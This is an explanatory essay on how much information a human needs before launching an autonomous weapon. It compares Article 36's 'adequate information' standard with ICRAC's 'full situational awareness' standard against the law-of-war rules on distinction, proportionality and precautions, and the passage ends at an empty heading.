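# How much must a human know before using an autonomous weapon? The adequate-information and full-situational-awareness standards of meaningful human control

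## What the law of war expects an attacker to know

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose an army officer is about to launch a small aircraft that carries an explosive charge and will circle over ten kilometres of road, then dive on any armoured vehicle its sensors recognise. The officer knows that an enemy column used the road this morning. The newest photograph of the road is two hours old, and there is a village at the northern end. After the launch, software will determine which vehicle the aircraft strikes, where and when. How much must the officer know for the launch to be lawful?

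States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework for restricting particular kinds of arms. Many of the governments and organisations involved want to keep these weapons under "meaningful human control", the degree and kind of human control over attacks that they think the law should require. They disagree about what this control involves, including how much a human must know. Article 36, the British organisation that coined the phrase, asked in 2013 for "adequate contextual information". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area".

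The organisation Article 36 shares its name with Article 36 of *Additional Protocol (I) to the Geneva Conventions* (1977), which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. ICRAC is a different body from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The proposals from Article 36 and ICRAC would add to rules that already bind most officers in this position, and those rules already include legal requirements about information.

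### Targets, attacks and awareness

The United States has used almost the same definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept that definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, sensors take in the surroundings, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the particular target and may never know what it was. In the officer's case, the profile might combine the heat and outline of a tracked armoured vehicle, which an armoured ambulance on the same chassis could match just as well.

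An "attack" in the law of war is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, and planners must make their legal judgements about each attack. One attack may contain several strikes. Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), accepted this but argued that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept. Without one, a government could approve a whole operation on its broad expected results even if the operation contained many separate violations. The officer's flight over ten kilometres of road might count as a single attack. A hundred such aircraft hunting across a province for a week would be much harder to count as one, and the more an attack covers, the less anybody can know about each strike in it.

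"Situational awareness" comes from research on pilots and other operators of complex machinery. The engineer Mica Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Someone watching a road might perceive six vehicles, comprehend that they are enemy armour heading for the front, and project that they will reach the village in twenty minutes, when people will be in the street. For Endsley, awareness is a state of the person, so a correct picture on a screen does not add to it unless the operator takes it in.

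Operators can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s. Later experimenters have sorted the errors it causes into omissions, where people miss an event because the computer did not flag it, and commissions, where they follow wrong advice although other instruments contradict it. An officer with this bias may know very little about the road beyond what the software reports.

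### The rules that call for information

The first rule the officer must satisfy is distinction, which allows an attacker to direct force only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including any attack not directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The officer therefore needs current information, because a tank that was a military objective in the morning may be a burnt-out wreck by the afternoon, with villagers stripping it for parts.

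Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, the rule requires what Endsley calls projection. The officer needs some idea of who will be near the road at any time during the aircraft's flight, and of how large an area its charge will affect.

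Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties of inquiry. Jean-François Queguiner, whose inventory of precautions in attack draws mainly on the article, quotes its opening requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. They must also choose means and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm, and refrain from any attack that would be disproportionate. The article also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

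That last duty is hard to apply to a weapon that chooses its own target. The paragraph does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent, and if nobody is watching the road, the duty to act on it never arises. Moyes read the provision as implying that a capacity to cancel should exist. The ICRC (2019), in a paper for the CCW, went further and called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" against unpredictability, while warning that even these were no panacea. However, artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell, and few lawyers think that Article 57 outlaws artillery. A shell lands within a minute or so of the decision, whereas the officer's aircraft may circle for hours. The case for a means of intervention therefore grows with the time between the decision and the strike.

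The United States has signed but not ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty does not bind it, but customary law does. The ICRC explains in its online casebook that customary law contains rules on the conduct of hostilities that parallel the Protocol's, and that these apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. It is still open to dispute whether every detail of the treaty, including the rule on doubt, has an equivalent in customary law.

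Lawyers also disagree about whether a human must make the legal judgements. The ICRC (2026) holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement specific to the context, and that people cannot delegate the determination of lawfulness to a machine process. Moyes reached a similar position from the structure of the rules, arguing that a machine that fires at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process the commander anticipated when assessing the planned attack, and is not itself applying the law. Some lawyers reply that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and that a sufficiently good machine could one day complete it. This reply affects how verification is divided after launch, but does much less to reduce what the officer must know beforehand. To launch a machine that verifies targets is itself to decide upon an attack, and the officer still needs grounds for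 thinking that the machine will verify them correctly where it is sent.

### What "feasible" means

States have limited what "everything feasible" requires. The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states, including the United Kingdom, adopted the same reading when they ratified Additional Protocol I.

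The required information therefore varies with the situation. If a reconnaissance drone could photograph the road again in ten minutes and the attack is not urgent, the officer ought to send it. If the column is about to fire on the officer's own troops and the drone is an hour away, the officer may have to rely on the two-hour-old photograph. The danger to civilians also matters. The officer has more reason to spend time and accept risk in checking if there is a village beside the road than if the road crosses open desert.

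In 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual*, the legal guidance for its personnel, adding a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, with examples of common measures. The department also stated that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", even in high-intensity conflict, based on a good-faith assessment of the information they have at the time.

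Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions in operations at sea or in the air, while its other paragraphs refer to what is feasible. The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, notes the difference, and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats the "reasonable" standard as a little less demanding. That standard does not apply to the officer on the road, because attacks from the air against targets on land remain under the stricter wording.

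Feasibility depends partly on what an army has prepared, since an officer can consult a map of civilian movement only if somebody has drawn one. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm, and replaced the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. If that account is right, some checks that were practicable for an American commander a few years ago may no longer be. It would be perverse if a government could reduce its officers' duties by dismantling its own sources of information, and the duty of constant care weighs against reading the law that way. But the text of Article 57 does not specify a minimum level of reconnaissance that a state must provide.

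### When the attacker is in doubt

Information usually leaves some doubt, which Additional Protocol I addresses in two articles. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

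The difference between "consider" and "presume" was deliberate, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The drafters replaced "presumed" in the rule on persons partly because several delegations wanted a text that soldiers could readily understand, and partly to keep the rule separate from the formal presumption that protects captured fighters who claim prisoner-of-war status. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule was a modest instruction against shooting first and asking questions later. They also note that governments have narrowed it. The United Kingdom applies it only to "substantial doubt", and under Norway's military manual, commanders must weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

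The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, denied until 2023 that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would reward enemies who hide among civilians. The 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that this requirement does not make courtroom rules of evidence apply in combat.

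Nasu and Watts object that the new text is broader than Additional Protocol I, because the treaty duty arises only when there is doubt, while the Manual makes protection the starting point for every decision. They also regard the rule's customary status as unsettled. In the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former legal adviser to US forces made the more practical complaint that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and the Manual does not state how much certainty a commander needs to overcome the presumption. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the 2015 version, which forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" without explaining where speculation ends.

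The rule on doubt also applies oddly to the officer with the autonomous aircraft, because doubt about a target requires somebody who is looking at it or at evidence about it. The officer will never see the particular vehicle, so can only have doubts in advance about everything that fits the profile on this road in the next few hours, such as how many might be ambulances or carry soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nasu and Watts explain that the presumption for objects does not extend to means of transport, so it would give little help if the profile also covered lorries. The officer would still have to treat any occupant whose status was in doubt as a civilian.

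### Judging the decision afterwards

Courts that review such decisions judge them by how the situation appeared to the attacker at the time, even if he turned out to be wrong. The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried in 1947 and 1948. In the autumn of 1944, Rendulic withdrew his army through the Norwegian province of Finnmark and ordered his troops to remove the population and destroy their houses, to deny shelter to the Soviet forces he believed were close behind him. The pursuit never came in the strength he feared. The judges wrote that the destruction could well appear unnecessary in retrospect, but held that they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. They acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others. They also required that a commander reach his judgement after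 considering all the factors and existing possibilities.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied an objective standard in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), which counters the impression that the Rendulic judgment, taken alone, might give of favouring a commander who sees little. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial chamber asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available to the perpetrator. To apply the rule of distinction between civilians and combatants, it asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on that information, that the potential target was a combatant.

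In the proportionality formula, "in the circumstances" excludes hindsight and information that only other people had. "Reasonably well-informed" and "reasonable use" mean that a commander cannot defend himself by saying he never read the report on his desk. The chamber applied the test to a shelling that had killed and wounded people at a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), records that about half of the victims were soldiers. The judges still found that anyone planning the attack would clearly have expected excessive civilian casualties.

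Governments had already insisted on the same point of view. When Germany ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that a commander's decision must be judged on all the information available to him at the time, not on hindsight. The Galić chamber cited this declaration with approval. The United Kingdom's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available". This wording makes it clearer that information the commander had not received may still count if a reasonable effort would have obtained it.

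The ICTY was deciding criminal liability, which requires more than a breach of Article 57. The judges held that an attacker must act "wilfully", which includes recklessness but not mere negligence. They also said the prosecution must show that the attacker was aware, or should have been aware, that the victims were civilians, though "should have been aware" is hard to reconcile with excluding negligence. A soldier who is in doubt before an attack must treat the person as a civilian, but at trial the prosecution must prove that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. An officer can therefore break the rules on information without committing a crime, so an acquittal does not show that the officer knew enough.

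### The quantity that the law leaves open

These rules require attackers to make a reasonable effort to find out what they are attacking, and they limit later judgement to what the attackers knew or could reasonably have learned. They do not specify how recent a photograph must be, how many sources must agree or how probable it must be that a vehicle is hostile. This usually works well enough for a rifleman or a pilot who can see the target, because little time passes between judging the target and striking it.

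An autonomous weapon can strike long after the officer decides to launch it. If the officer launches at noon and the aircraft strikes at two, a court that follows the Galić test will start with what the officer could have known at noon. What happened on the road between launch and strike matters for the duty to cancel only if there was some way to learn about it and act on it. An officer whose weapon sends nothing back might therefore appear less responsible than one who watches a live picture and misreads it. Article 57 partly remedies this by requiring precautions in the choice of weapon. If a model with a video link was available and would have reduced the danger to the village, the officer needs a reason for not using it. Where no such model is available, the remaining question is whether the officer knew enough at noon to launch at all.

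In Article 36's 2016 paper, Moyes gave an example of how hard that can be to settle. He imagined a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. If the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about, it may be reasonable to treat the strikes as one attack on one military objective. He then supposed that the vehicles spread over an increasingly wide area, which the commander understands less and less, and asked when that understanding becomes too limited to support a legal assessment. He concluded that existing law alone does not settle the question.

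## Article 36's proposal: adequate information about target, weapon and context

Article 36 developed its standard in a dispute over British policy. In March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, Ministry of Defence officials had taken a different position in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. They imagined a drone that searches an area for one type of target and reports each find to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. They wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. They considered this "entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

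The ministry had described proportionality and distinction as problems that were difficult for a machine to "solve" and would probably require some form of artificial intelligence. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) called this a rather naive conception of the law and answered that these rules have no such solution. Nobody can state the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement each time, and the law has force because people who could break it choose not to.

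Article 36 also made a more practical complaint, that the ministry gave its forces no guidance on how to limit where, or for how long, an autonomous weapon operates. The ministry had written that some autonomy was probably achievable already, where targets are easy to distinguish and little else is around them. Article 36 agreed that such weapons existed, citing the guns that defend ships against missiles and certain munitions that use sensors to look for a target. Their defenders argue that using them is lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls the area or duration of the weapon's operation. But every autonomous weapon has a human who sets its mission parameters, so a promise of "human control" that meant only this would not rule out any of them.

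### The four kinds of information

Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control over an individual attack: information, action and accountability. Under the information requirement, "a human operator, and others responsible for attack planning" must know about the target area, the reason for suggesting any specific object as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action, which rules out a weapon that fires unless somebody objects in time. The people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

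For the target area, the organisation asked for "adequate contextual information". An attacker who knows only the coordinates of a place, or the type of vehicle that might be there, does not have enough information. The officer who plans to send an explosive aircraft over ten kilometres of road would need to know about the village at the northern end and have some idea of who travels on the road at that hour. "Adequate" implies that the officer will not know everything. Article 36 used the word for this item only, although it can hardly have expected complete knowledge of the other three.

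Requiring a reason for each suggested target rules out approving a bare marker on a screen. The supervisor in the ministry's example would have to know what led the software to pick out this lorry, perhaps its shape or a radio signal, to judge whether the reason is a good one. The requirement suits that supervisor better than the officer on the road, because nobody suggests a specific object to the officer. A strict reading would rule out every autonomous weapon, including the ships' guns. On a looser reading, the user must know the target profile and why the objects that match it are likely to be military. The organisation adopted something close to this reading in 2016.

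The requirement for information on mission objectives rules out an operator who can identify a target but does not know why it is to be destroyed. Suppose the officer's superiors want to stop the column from reaching the front by evening. If the column has already turned back, destroying it may bring a much smaller advantage. An officer who does not know the purpose cannot weigh that advantage against the expected harm to the villagers.

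The requirement on effects covers the immediate and longer-term results of using the weapon "in that context". A manufacturer's figure for the blast in open ground would not satisfy it if the aircraft may strike beside a row of mud-brick houses. Longer-term effects might include a broken water main or an unexploded charge left in a field. Because the officer does not know where on the road the strike will happen, the assessment has to cover the worst places as well as the likely ones.

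Article 36 placed the duty on planners as well as the operator, but did not say whether each of them must have all of this information. Armies divide such knowledge among people such as an intelligence officer who knows about the column, an engineer who knows the warhead, and a staff officer who knows the plan for the day. Few headquarters could comply if each person had to know everything, but if they owe the duty only as a team, the operator might use the weapon knowing almost nothing.

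### Outcome, technology and context

Article 36 returned to these questions in April 2016, in papers for a CCW meeting in Geneva. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) started from the premises that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a human who presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

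Moyes repeated both premises in Article 36's own background paper. He did not define cognitive clarity, but someone who presses the button without it may well have all the relevant information on the screen and not understand it, or not be ready to act differently because of it. Adequate information is therefore partly a state of the person, as awareness is for Endsley.

Moyes regrouped the four kinds of information under three headings, writing that users need "accurate" information on the outcome they seek, the technology and the context of use. The outcome includes the consequences that the commander wants to avoid. For the technology, users must know how the weapon applies force, since a heavy charge that scatters fragments endangers more people than a single narrow projectile. They must also know which objects will match the target profile, "whether these are the commander's intended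 targets or not", which could include an armoured ambulance as well as a tank. The context includes the presence of civilians and civilian objects. "Accurate" is an odd substitute for "adequate", because information can be accurate and still leave out a village. Moyes dealt with quantity separately, writing that each element of control has its own test of sufficiency.

Moyes linked the three headings through predictability. A weapon that behaved identically in every trial may still be unpredictable in a place its user does not know, because the result depends on what its sensors detect there. Moyes argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation necessarily means less control. People and objects enter or leave in ways the commander could not anticipate, and the commander's own intentions may change after the launch. The comparison holds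 only between similar environments, because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small area on land.

Information also becomes outdated while the weapon is in the air. The officer's photograph of the road was two hours old at launch, so if the aircraft is still circling two hours later, the photograph is four hours old. Moyes concluded that a system operating for longer "may" need some capacity for timely intervention, such as a means of stopping it. He did not ask for a live view of the target area throughout, so his standard can allow a weapon that nobody watches, provided it does not operate for long.

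Moyes accepted that a commander's information may come from wider human and technological systems, but he argued that the understanding of outcome, technology and context must at some point "coalesce" so that somebody can make an informed judgement. A commander may thus rely on facts that other people gathered, but may not launch an attack on the assumption that somebody else has put them together. Moyes did not specify how far the commander must check those facts. He expected any investigation to begin with the human judgement that set off the attack, even if the cause turned out to be a malfunction or inaccurate information from elsewhere. In his scheme, the people who maintain the weapon and supply the information must also answer for their part.

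### How "an attack" could stretch

Moyes based his legal argument on Additional Protocol I. The protocol requires a specific military objective for each attack, judged in the circumstances at the time, and gives people the duties of verifying and weighing. Article 36 therefore concluded in its paper that people must make a legal judgement about each attack in the circumstances of the moment, and that a machine cannot proceed from one attack to another, or set itself a new military objective, without a further human judgement. Moyes noted that this argument does not depend on how capable machines become.

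Moyes also saw that a government could get around the requirement for a legal judgement on each attack by enlarging the attack, since one attack may contain many strikes. A commander who today approves an attack on one column might, with a weapon that searches for a day, approve an attack on every armoured vehicle in a district. With enough such weapons, the approval might cover a whole offensive. A human would still approve each attack and estimate the harm to civilians, but would know less and less about any particular vehicle or village. Moyes feared that this would dilute human legal judgement until it meant nothing, without anyone openly abandoning the requirement. He thought national reviews of new weapons were a poor safeguard, because the reviewers would be applying legal tests that the weapon itself was undermining.

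Existing law does set one limit on the area of an attack. Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. However, the rule covers only places with a concentration of civilians, and it does not limit how long an attack may last. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 stated that existing law gives no guidance on the duration or area of individual attacks. She was right about duration but slightly overstated the gap on area.

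Recent practice gives some support to the fear of stretching. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It now sees a trend towards loosening the limits on where forces may use these weapons and against which targets.

### The spreading vehicles

To illustrate Moyes's example of a group of fighting vehicles with invented details, suppose eight enemy vehicles are in a wood one kilometre across. A drone has just filmed the wood, and the commander knows that nobody lives there. A weapon that strikes the vehicles one by one, in an order its software determines, raises little difficulty, because the commander knows what the group is and has good reason to think that anything matching the target profile belongs to it.

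If the same vehicles disperse over an area of farmland five kilometres across, the drone can film only part of it at a time. The commander still knows how many vehicles there are and why they matter, but no longer knows who is near each one. An area twenty kilometres across includes a town, a main road and perhaps a medical unit with armoured ambulances. An object that matches the target profile may well not be one of the vehicles, and it is doubtful whether eight scattered vehicles are still one military objective.

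The weapon and the enemy force are the same in all three cases. The commander's knowledge decreases gradually, so no particular kilometre marks the point at which a legal judgement becomes unreasonable. Moyes treated this as a question about what the law can reasonably regard as a "specific military objective" and as "an attack". His elements of control suggest that the commander could confine the weapon to ground that the drone has filmed, shorten its flight, or decide separately about each cluster of vehicles. They do not establish which of these is necessary, or when.

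### What counts as adequate

Moyes acknowledged in Article 36's paper that it is not clear what level of information about the context is "sufficient" for an informed legal judgement, and that listing the elements of control does not immediately supply the answer. A critic could fairly call the standard circular, since it defines adequate information as information that supports an informed judgement, and an informed judgement as one that rests on adequate information. In a working paper published by the American think tank CNAS (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had tried to avoid this circularity by tying sufficiency to the lawfulness of the action.

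Moyes replied that Article 36 had always presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate, not to settle it. If states replaced "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", they would still have to define the control they wanted. The same applies to "mindful" human control, the term Holland Michel (2026) prefers in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* to stress the role of the human mind.

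The phrase had some success as a device for negotiation. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, convened a meeting on it in May 2014, and Moyes took part, as the institute's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* records. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly backed the idea that humans must control each attack, according to *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre. But the reply does not help the officer, who has to decide about the launch before states have finished debating.

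Article 36 (2015) had already proposed a more useful standard to a CCW meeting. It said an attack must be sufficiently contained, in space and time, for a commander to acquire and assess the information needed to judge its military utility, necessity, moral acceptability, legality and risk to civilians. Under this standard, the officer limits the attack to the part of the road they can learn enough about. If they can get a fresh view of only the southern four kilometres, the aircraft should not search the other six. Article 36 added that users also lose control when a weapon relies on broader sensor indicators, or when more people and objects in the area match them. "Sufficiently" is still imprecise, but an army could write orders based on this standard.

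In her 2023 evidence, Minor asked the British government more specific questions, most of which Article 36 had first drafted in 2019. She asked whether it would accept a weapon whose users know the intended targets but not the physical characteristics the weapon will react to, as may happen when developers build its target profile with a neural network. She also asked whether users should set the number of strikes in each attack, and whether the legal judgement should be made close enough in time to the strike to remain relevant to the circumstances.

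Minor wrote that users must sufficiently understand a weapon's effects in the area of use, including which unintended objects will fall within its target profile. If the profile consists of a heat pattern and an outline, testers can check the objects likely to match it. But nobody can list in advance everything that a neural network will misclassify as a tank. Applied strictly, the requirement would therefore exclude many weapons that recognise targets in this way. Read this way, Article 36's standard is much stricter than the word "adequate" suggests.

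### Changes in Article 36's position since 2024

The organisation now writes more about understanding than about information. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a response to a CCW draft, asked for a general requirement that users have a "sufficient functional understanding" of the system and of the context in which they deploy it. They should know what will trigger a strike, in "concrete rather than abstract circumstances of use". Minor (2024) told the delegates in *No reason to delay negotiations* that the draft lacked this requirement. Such a rule would exclude someone who presses the button with the facts on a screen but does not understand them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that Article 36 helped to found, has kept up the demand, and in a March 2026 statement on a later draft it called users' functional understanding a key component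 of meaningful human control.

Article 36 wants a categorical prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, however well their users understand them. This is partly because a person's status as a combatant depends on context and can change, and partly because the organisation believes that reducing people to objects for a sensor is an affront to human dignity. It therefore now applies the adequate-information standard only to weapons that target vehicles, buildings and other objects.

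In September 2025, a group of 42 states declared that the CCW's draft was ready for negotiation. Article 36's commentary on the declaration, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree that*, criticised the British government for not joining them. Article 36 supported negotiations even though the draft referred to "appropriate human judgement and control" and did not prohibit weapons that target people, an omission it thought unlikely to change soon. Accepting this wording was consistent with what Moyes had written about adjectives in 2016. The lack of a prohibition was a greater concession, and Article 36 continued to call such a prohibition critical for protecting civilians.

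A larger change came in March 2026 and concerned decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve but do not fire. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. Those rules should prevent such systems from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, they wrote, and require states to be open about the targeting functions they use. In 2013, Article 36 had asked only that the operator know why an object had come up as a target, and in 2016 Moyes had accepted information from technological systems as long as somebody combined it into an informed judgement. Guyot and Moyes justify the stricter position by pointing to a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation", but they cite no particular cases.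 They also do not explain where a recommendation begins. For example, software that outlines vehicles in a photograph helps an analyst to see them, but it partly chooses the targets if it outlines only the vehicles it classes as hostile.

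## ICRAC's proposal: full awareness of the target area

On 14 May 2014, the second day of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Denise Garcia read out ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014). ICRAC (2025) describes itself as a civil-society organisation, founded in 2009, of experts in fields such as artificial intelligence, robotics, philosophy and international law. Its 2014 statement listed three "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful control, the first of which included full awareness of the target area.

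ICRAC derived the conditions from what computers do badly. It accepted that computers respond faster than people and are better at dull, repetitive tasks. But it argued that many targeting decisions, especially a justified decision not to fire, are subjective, and that judging proportionality requires the deliberate reasoning of an experienced commander. Unforeseen events in war also force people to change plans at the last minute. ICRAC did not expect an autonomous weapon to adapt to such events predictably, and it warned that an enemy could trick one into firing at the wrong targets. It emphasized noticing and reacting to change because it wanted the people in control to make up for these weaknesses.

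This reasoning depends more on the state of technology than Article 36's does. ICRAC said computers were unlikely to meet the requirements of the law "within the foreseeable future", so a government with better target-recognition software could reply that its software now meets them. However, ICRAC also held that no calculation can balance civilian lives against military advantage, and that claim would apply however good the software became.

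### The three conditions

The first condition requires a commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area and its context, and to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. The officer who wants to send an explosive aircraft over ten kilometres of road has only a two-hour-old photograph, which would not be enough. The officer would need a current picture of the road and the village, and a way to learn if, for example, a convoy of refugees had caught up with the enemy column. Article 36's standard can allow a weapon that nobody watches if its flight is short, but ICRAC's can hardly do so, because people can't respond to a change they cannot perceive.

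The second condition concerns what the commander does with this knowledge. A commander could watch a perfect live picture and still approve forty strikes an hour by reflex. ICRAC therefore required "active cognitive participation in the attack" and enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects. To consider accidental effects, the commander must know something about how the weapon can fail. This is the closest that ICRAC's 2014 conditions come to requiring knowledge of the weapon itself, which Article 36 listed separately.

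The third condition is a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. It overlaps with the first, which already requires an ability to react. Before launch, the officer can react to a change by not launching, but once the aircraft is in the air, the officer needs a working radio link and an aircraft that will respond to a command to stop. An ordinary artillery shell does not meet this condition, and Horowitz and Scharre raised a similar objection to the demand for full awareness, using the catapult as their example.

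ICRAC required one person to meet the whole standard, whereas Article 36 wrote of an operator "and others responsible for attack planning". ICRAC did not say whether this person must see the area directly or may learn about it from other people's reports. A commander who hears from a drone crew and a patrol could have full awareness in Endsley's sense, if the reports are current and the commander understands them. But each person who relays a report adds delay, and the commander must be able to react to changes as they happen.

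### Why a supervisor accepts a bad target

ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey (2018), set out the psychology behind these conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He published the guidelines for another CCW meeting on 10 April 2018, nearly four years after the statement. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberative thinking. People use the first kind to ride a bicycle and the second to make a diplomatic decision. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic thinking comes first, but people can override it when a task is new or needs active attention.

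Sharkey listed four weaknesses of automatic thinking that make it unsuitable for supervising weapons. The first is that people thinking automatically overlook ambiguity and suppress doubt, so when something looks as though it might be a legitimate target, they feel sure that it is one. Sharkey did not make the connection here, but this weakness could defeat the rule that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, because an operator who feels no doubt would not apply it.

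People also invent causes and intentions to connect fragments of information. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. A third weakness is the tendency to believe suggestions and look for confirmation, which includes automation bias. Finally, people build a coherent story from the evidence in front of them and ignore what is missing. Sharkey imagined an operator who might mistake a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter, when a quick look around could reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

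The wolf example supports the demand for awareness of the whole area, because the operator's mistake comes from too narrow a view. The other three weaknesses support the demand for time and active thought. An operator who has already decided that the rakes are rifles may not change their mind after seeing more of the farmyard. Sharkey's psychological argument therefore supports ICRAC's second condition more strongly than its first, and gives no reason to think that more information would be enough by itself.

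### The five levels of control

Sharkey then adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines, and judged each level by whether it leaves room for deliberation.

| Level | Division of work | Verdict in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | "The ideal" |
| 2 | A program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack | "Could be acceptable" if the human has the time and attention to deliberate |
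| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable, because it produces automation bias |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable, because a short time limit leaves no room for doubt |
| 5 | A program selects a target and starts the attack without human involvement | Unacceptable, because the weapon is autonomous in selecting targets and applying force |

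Sharkey went well beyond Article 36 on Level 3. Article 36 had asked that a supervisor approving a drone's suggested targets know the reason for each suggestion. Sharkey considered the arrangement itself unacceptable, citing an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in which operators became markedly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 is thin, however. A program that presents one target for a decision is at Level 3, while one that lists five and highlights the best is at Level 2. Sharkey warned that operators may accept the top target on a ranked list without scrutiny unless they have enough time and attention. The time an operator spends on each target may therefore matter more than the number of targets on the screen.

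Sharkey also had a legal objection to Level 4. The attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, and he thought that treating silence as permission undermined the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. The officer's aircraft is at Level 4 if it sends back video and accepts a command to stop, and at Level 5 if it has no link. Sharkey's scale would rule out both versions, however much the officer knew about the road.

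On 11 April 2018, Sharkey told delegates on behalf of ICRAC that a weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous (ICRAC 2018). On this view, no amount of information would let a commander launch an autonomous weapon and still meet ICRAC's standard. Moyes, by contrast, had described conditions under which a commander could launch one and remain in control.

### From "minimum" to "ideal"

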